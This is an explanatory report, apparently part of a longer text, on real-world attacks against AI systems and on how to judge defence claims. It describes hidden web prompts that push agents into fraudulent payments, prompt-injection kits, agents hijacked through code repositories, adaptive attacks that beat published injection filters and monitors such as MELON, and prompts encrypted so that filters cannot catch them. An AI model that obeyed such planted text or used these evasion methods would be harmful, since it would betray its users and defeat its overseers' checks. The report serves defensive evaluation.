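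VirusTotal is a service where people upload suspicious files to see which antivirus programs flag them. In 2020 researchers at McAfee, an antivirus company, noticed an unusually large number of samples from one ransomware family. Somebody had used a program to generate many variants of the same file, some of which could not run. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, lists this as poisoning because security companies may train classifiers on shared samples. However, nobody has identified a classifier that learned something wrong from these files, and the uploader's motive is unknown.

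Poisoning is much harder to observe than evasion, which leaves an input that someone can inspect. A poisoned record may look ordinary, and its effect may appear months later, only on inputs that the attacker chose. The developer would then have to trace one wrong answer back to a few records among millions. Outsiders cannot do this because most companies keep their training data private. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that poisoning is rare.

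### Websites that ask agents for money

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described a website designed to make AI agents pay its owner. According to Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the site poses as software documentation and uses keywords to rank high in search results. Off-screen text instructs agents to clear an error by buying a $3 developer licence. The agent can pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet. The site offers human visitors the same fake licence.

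Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it in a sandbox with 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them. Zscaler, which sells protection against such attacks, did not report that any agent in real use had paid. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but SC Media reports that no payment matched the small sum requested. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the sum low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

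Another site impersonated DeBank, a tool for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it first. No model accepted the fake site as legitimate when Zscaler also supplied the official site. Without the official site, one model accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and a different model accepted it when it appeared alone.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attempt working on a deployed system.

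Criminals can also buy tools that write prompt injections for them. The security company Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, which news outlets covered in August 2026, reports subscriptions advertised on criminal forums from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, web pages and calendar invitations that contain hidden instructions. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an assistant may process one before the user has accepted it. But Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process the hidden text in one sample PDF as the attacker intended. The advertisements also don't show how many people bought the tools or whether anyone used them to steal anything.

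### Counting planted instructions

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the most detailed count so far. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public crawl from October 2025, for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and then checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. Searches of two indexes of internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections, some of which had several aims:

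| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage | 8,469 |
| Stop AI systems from using personal data or other content | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 |
| Promote a website, product or person | 1,521 |
| Run harmful commands | 157 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

About 78% of the injections came from the websites' operators, many of whom were trying to keep AI systems away from their content. Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models asked to summarise the page. Small models given the page as plain text followed 8% of the injections, and closed commercial models followed 0.6% across all page formats. An agent with tools might behave differently.

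Google scanned the same public archive and reported in April 2026 that it had found mainly pranks, search manipulation and attempts to deter AI agents. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases.

Both groups searched for familiar phrases, which makes crude injections much easier to find than subtle ones. They could not find injections in private emails or on sites that display them only to AI agents, so neither count would include an attack like EchoLeak, which arrived by email. The figures therefore cover only part of the public web and don't measure how often agents encounter injections in their work.

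Some academics have used the same method on AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions, such as a request for only positive comments. One author defended the text as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Nikkei did not show that the instructions had changed any decision about a paper.

Researchers have also tested attacks on live products. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes how an attacker can register code repositories under names that coding assistants are likely to invent. An assistant that downloads such a repository trusts its files as part of the user's project. The attack worked on all six assistants tested, including Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot Chat. None refused to run the attacker's code on the basis of its content, even when the files contained crude commands addressed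 to AI agents.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied responsibility. Binance's account of the attack, quoted in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), lists "compromised internal AI tooling" as one of several techniques.

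The successful intrusion began when an engineer downloaded malicious code as an assignment for a fake job interview. The attackers spread from that device to two others, reached the tools that control the company's wallets and used stolen credentials to start the transfers. The internal AI tools helped them reach the wallet engineers' devices, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

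People disagree about how much the AI tools mattered. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) emphasises the interview. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the hijacked tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. Binance says that no single mistake or breach caused the theft.

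In the statements that Greig quotes, Binance does not explain how the attackers took over the AI tooling. They may have used prompt injection, planting text for a model to read, or they may have broken in by ordinary means, replacing the software or logging in with stolen credentials. Greig reports that the first compromised device let them replace legitimate tools with malicious ones, which makes an ordinary break-in at least as plausible as prompt injection. The theft shows that an internal AI tool can help an intruder, but it is not yet evidence of a successful attack on a model.

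### What incident databases miss

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, and found that many involved no malicious attacker. In some cases, academics had tested a production system. ATLAS is useful for learning which methods are possible, but its case count is a poor guide to how often criminals use those methods.

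Databases also omit attacks that nobody notices and those where a company quietly fixes the vulnerability. Other attacks may be recorded under a different category. If a man wears a wig to fool the classifier in an identity check, for example, the police may record the case as benefits fraud without mentioning the classifier.

Entries can also be exaggerated. According to the AI-generated summary of Zscaler's findings in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), the websites caused unauthorised payments and financial losses. But the only agent payments Zscaler reported took place in its own sandbox, with no real money at risk.

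### Why simple methods dominate

Attackers rarely have a target's weights or detailed feedback from it, and they can stop looking once a crude method works. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) judged unsophisticated attacks more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. Jailbreaks can also be simple. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had got Claude to help them by posing as security testers and splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks.

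Some intruders do not need to fool a model. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes a honeypot, a decoy that imitated a language-model server with no password and recorded what intruders did. Intruders hid malicious code in model files, uploaded fake models under existing names and ran programs that mined cryptocurrency. One intruder altered a prompt to solicit Bitcoin.

In practice, a model is usually a small part of a larger system, and an attacker has to get past the rest of it as well. Researchers often assume that the attacker can bypass any defence outside the model, an assumption that Eykholt and Ahmed (2024) criticise in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. Eykholt had earlier helped to design the stickers that fooled a stop-sign classifier.

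Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to switch to attacking AI systems while deceiving people still works so well. Google adds that prompt injection used to be difficult and hijacked systems often could not reliably carry out harmful actions. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate more of their work.

### What to defend first

The bank in the earlier example should start by testing its classifiers against changes that criminals already make, and have people review the uncertain cases. It should put passwords on its model servers and keep records of who supplied each training label. It also needs a rehearsed procedure for revoking access quickly. Binance lost time because it had to work out such a procedure during the theft.

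The bank's agent needs stricter limits than past incidents alone would justify. Few confirmed losses are known, but planting text takes few resources, and researchers have made such attacks work on live products. A spending limit would not stop an attacker from collecting $3 payments from many agents, so the software should also check the recipient against an approved list.

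## How can anyone tell whether a defence works?

A company that sells the bank a prompt-injection filter might report that the filter stopped 99% of attacks in a standard test. Such tests normally use a fixed list of attacks, most of them written before the filter existed. A real attacker can try the filter, find out what it blocks and write something else. Adaptive attacks copy this behaviour, and many defences with excellent published results fail against them.

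Researchers who study image classifiers learned how to test defences from a long series of broken ones, including those that relied on gradient masking, and now have strong standard attacks such as AutoAttack. There is no equivalent standard attack for language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that tests of language-model defences are worse than tests of image-classifier defences were a decade ago. Researchers often reuse old lists of prompts, or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

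### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three change the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model on known attacks, and four are detectors. The other two rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a request to summarise the same tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON flags the results as containing an injection.

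Every attack in the study repeats one loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores the defended system's response, keeps the best attempts and uses them to write the next ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient search swapped tokens to make the target answer more probable. They used it on only one defence, because they consider it unreliable for language models.
- Reinforcement learning trained an attacking model, which had five tries per session and 32 sessions per case.
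- Evolutionary search had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier attempts, while another model rated each one from 1 to 10. It could query the target up to 800 times per case.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the defences' own papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Attacks that used reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained with a later version of the SecAlign method, 2% of *AgentDojo*'s fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of the search-based attacks.

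The table shows results for two models on 80 *AgentDojo* cases. "Fixed" refers to a single standard attack text. Under "search", a case counts as broken if any query worked. The first column of figures shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini | Fixed, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Fixed, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
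| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the text's source) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeated request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

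The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A company could therefore add any filter to that model, even a useless one, and truthfully report a 0% success rate for the attack.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defences that change the prompt add no robustness. That fits the Gemini figures but not those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search's success from 75% to 47%. The headline figure of 90% also depends on the model, since every defence on GPT-5 Mini did better than that. The researchers expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

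As a group, people did better than the programs. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while one run of the automated search succeeded in 69%. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar result with other attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. Neither result covers every kind of defence. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, in which the agent finishes its plan before reading the planted text, because these were certain to resist the attacks in most of the scenarios tested.

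### Is such an attacker realistic?

These attackers had a lot of information that someone who emails a stranger's assistant does not get. The search received each detector's confidence score, the reinforcement-learning attacker could read the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence, and participants in the competition watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how many resources an attacker needs to break it. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Some real protections, such as encryption, do rely on attacks needing a lot of computation, but breaking good encryption would take more than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day does not offer comparable protection.

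This is a good reply to a paper that calls its defence robust, but it is less useful to the bank, which may be content to stop people who will give up after ten tries. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. But where the search in their study succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was only 13 to 110, depending on the defence and model.

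Keeping the defence secret did not help much either. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B even when the attacker did not know about it. Once the attacker knew how MELON worked, it wrote injections that instructed the agent to ignore them when summarising, and the rate rose to 95%. An attacker can also get some of the missing feedback by buying the same product and practising on their own account.

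### What a 1% success rate means

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A system with a 1% attack success rate can therefore be fairly safe or very unsafe, depending on how many attempts the attacker can make.

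The same arithmetic limits what a test with no failures can prove. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent attempts without a failure. Its chance of getting through 300 is still 5%, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 attempts can't rule out a failure rate just under 1%.

Real attempts are often not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a defence always fails on 1 case in 100 and never fails on the other 99. The attacker's average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on each case still break only that one. Repeated sampling of jailbreaks, described earlier, falls between this extreme and full independence because some requests are much harder than others. Repeating an input gains the attacker nothing if the model always gives the same answer to it, and an operator may close the account after a few suspicious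 messages.

An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts, at least for a while. In the twelve-defence study, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Several short searches from different starting points might therefore find more attacks than a single long search. A report should state the number of separate runs as well as the number of queries.

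Success rates per attempt can mislead in a competition too. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of participants' submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with the detector PromptGuard. Prizes went to the shortest successful texts, so people who had found one that worked kept submitting shorter versions of it. That probably explains the higher rate, rather than PromptGuard making the agent easier to hijack.

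### AI systems that break defences

Until recently, a thorough adaptive attack took an expert weeks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could build such attacks against defences for image classifiers in *AutoAdvExBench*. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitably varied defences with published code, but could get the code to run for only 46 papers, which supplied 51 defences. Another 24 defences, with code rewritten to be easy to follow, came from a course for students.

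*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether agents can break defences. Each agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual perturbation bound. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its normal level. In the first version, from March 2025, one agent broke 75% of the student exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences broke 21%. In the final version, several agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences.

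The agents worked in stages, which shows where they failed. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in the required form and found gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and the full attack on 11. None of the models tested in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that the old version did not have. So a defence could survive because its code was old or untidy. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much better at programming.

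An attempt to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. At that price, developers have little excuse for not testing their own defences, and a journal could run the test on every submission.

Agents can now improve attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 existing methods for finding adversarial suffixes. The agent wrote a new method, tested it on a fixed computing budget, read the results and tried again, for about 100 rounds. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best new method got 80% of 40 weapons-related requests past it, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method.

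Another experiment developed attack methods on small, unrelated models by making them output random tokens. The best method made Meta SecAlign 70B output a chosen word in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. Making a model write "Hacked" is much easier than making an agent move money, and all these attacks need the target's weights. However, a developer has its own model's weights and can run such a search before release.

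The agent mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas. Its best loss on the random-token task was 2.12 when it started with only one method, compared with 0.12 when it started with the full collection. Its strength may therefore be applying published knowledge quickly, which is also most of what it takes to break an ordinary defence.

Researchers have also used automated attackers against agents. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) had one AI system look for general weaknesses in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then tested the resulting attacks on new cases. With one attempt per case, the attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best competing search. The new system ran on stronger language models than its competitors in this comparison, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-Red and the agent swarm described earlier are other examples of automated attackers.

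Criminals can rent the same models. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents make ordinary hacking profitable by running many attempts in parallel, even if most fail. Attackers can use agents in the same way against defences for AI systems, so a test result goes out of date as attackers improve. *Claudini* proposes automated research of this kind as the minimum standard for testing a defence. That seems right as a minimum, since people still found attacks that the programs in the twelve-defence study missed.

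### Detecting is about as hard as classifying

Some claims about a defence look doubtful before anyone attacks it. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting adversarial images is closely linked to classifying them correctly. Many researchers had assumed that detection would be easier.

Suppose a detector accepts an ordinary image x and labels it correctly. For every altered version within a distance ε, it either gives the right label or rejects the image. Anyone can turn this detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

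1. Run the detector on the altered image x̂. If it accepts x̂, use its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use that label.

The search must succeed, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector never accepts a wrong label for an image that close to x. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect two flipped digits but correct only one.

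Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε. In both directions, converting one into the other may take an impractical amount of computation, because it requires searching a vast number of images. The proof therefore does not provide a usable classifier. It also does not show that detection is impossible.

Suspicious claims about detectors are easier to spot because a robust detector can be converted into a classifier that resists changes half as large. One paper claimed that its CIFAR-10 detector had 75% robust accuracy against L2 changes of up to 2.9. If this were true, the conversion would give a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a similar breakthrough, which their papers didn't mention. One paper claimed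 that its detector resisted changes larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class.

A detector could in theory be that good. Unlimited computation at the time of use might make classifiers far more robust, but Tramèr knew of no way to use it and argued that lack of data is the more likely limit. The proof also needs a measure of distance in which the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. The usual measure of a sticker's size lacks this property, so the result does not cover detectors of adversarial stickers.

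### Prompts that no fast filter can catch

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether a filter outside a language model can always catch harmful prompts. They proved that for some models it cannot, provided that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a long time to solve, even with many computers. The best-known one asks for the remainder when

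r^(2ᵗ) is divided by n, where n = p · q for two secret primes p and q.

The solver has to square r, take the remainder after dividing by n, and repeat this with each new remainder, for a total of t squarings. With r = 2, n = 33 and t = 5, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11, so they can divide 2⁵ = 32 by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20 and use the remainder, 12, as the exponent of r. Dividing 2¹² by 33 also leaves a remainder of 4. For very large t, this shortcut saves nearly all the work.

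The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key, so that the request looks like random bits. The attacker then hides these bits in innocent text. Suppose a program writes harmless prompts and often has to choose at random between two equally likely words. The attacker uses the encrypted bits to make these choices. The resulting prompt looks like any other from the program, but a model that has the program can recover the bits, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one.

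The theorem rules out a cheap filter that protects every possible model without looking inside it. It leaves several kinds of protection open:

- A filter that uses as much computation as the model could solve the puzzle too.
- A filter that reads the model's internal values, as the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ does, is outside the theorem and might notice the decrypted request.
- A cheap filter may still catch nearly all the prompts that people write for an ordinary model.

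The third possibility matters most in practice, because the model in the proof is built to find and decrypt hidden requests. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that flaws that once seemed artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum program in 2016. They also prove versions in which even a much more powerful filter fails, but in those the model holds a secret key and in effect helps the attacker, much like the undetectable backdoors described earlier.

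For filters on a model's answers, Ball and colleagues prove that there are harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones, even if the filter uses more computation than the model. In their proof, the harm depends on solving a puzzle hidden in the answer. That might describe a complicated business plan whose bad effects nobody can foresee, but it has little bearing on an openly written recipe for a poison, which a filter can recognise. The proofs show that no filter outside a model comes with a guarantee for all models, which is a narrower result than the paper's conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe.

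### Why attacks outnumber defences

Zhang argues that the way researchers earn recognition makes good defences scarce. To publish an attack, they need to show that one system fails under some conditions. A defence has to work on many models and against future attackers without making the system much slower or less useful, and a later paper may still show how to break it.

Zhang sorted the papers cited by 16 reviews of AI security and counted 644 attacks and 518 defences. Attacks outnumbered defences by 2.1 to 1 at security conferences and journals, but by 1.12 to 1 at AI venues. Some leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS, had more defences than attacks. The totals depend heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. One review of black-box attacks cited 172 attacks and 5 defences, and one of certified robustness cited 19 attacks and 162 defences.

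The number of papers also does not show how much defence work people do, since companies often keep theirs private. Zhang discusses two further objections. One is that researchers may need to understand the attacks before they can design good defences. This is less convincing for adversarial examples, which people have studied for more than a decade. The other is that the main shortage may be of engineers who can put existing defences into products. This seems largely right, and Zhang accepts it as a reason to reward deployment and maintenance as well as papers.

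More defence papers would not help much if their tests were weak. Journals could instead reward narrower claims, such as resistance to a stated attacker with a stated budget. A later attack outside those limits would not refute such a claim.

### What a defence claim should report

Some recent papers do parts of this well. *AttriGuard* (2026) states that its adaptive attacker sees only the agent's behaviour and has 200 attempts per case. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) averages its fixed-attack results over four runs and states that its sample is too small to measure how much the defence reduces performance on ordinary tasks.

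*APEX* (2026) reports a 0% attack success rate on two benchmarks, but omits the results of one adaptive attack because it did little better than the original attacks. The paper discloses the omission, but readers need the figures to judge whether the defence was strong or the attack was badly adapted. *APEX* also reports that a competing defence let fewer adaptive attacks through partly by rejecting more legitimate work.

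A credible claim should include:

- what the attacker knows, controls and sees after each attempt;
- which attacks the testers adapted to this defence, including those that failed, and how well they work on the same system without it;
- the number of attempts per case and of separate runs, with success rates both per attempt and per case;
- what counts as a success, and whether a person checked the automatic scoring;
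- how many ordinary tasks the system still completes, and how many harmless inputs it blocks, at the same settings;
- the uncertainty in these figures;
- code or access that lets other people attack the defence themselves.
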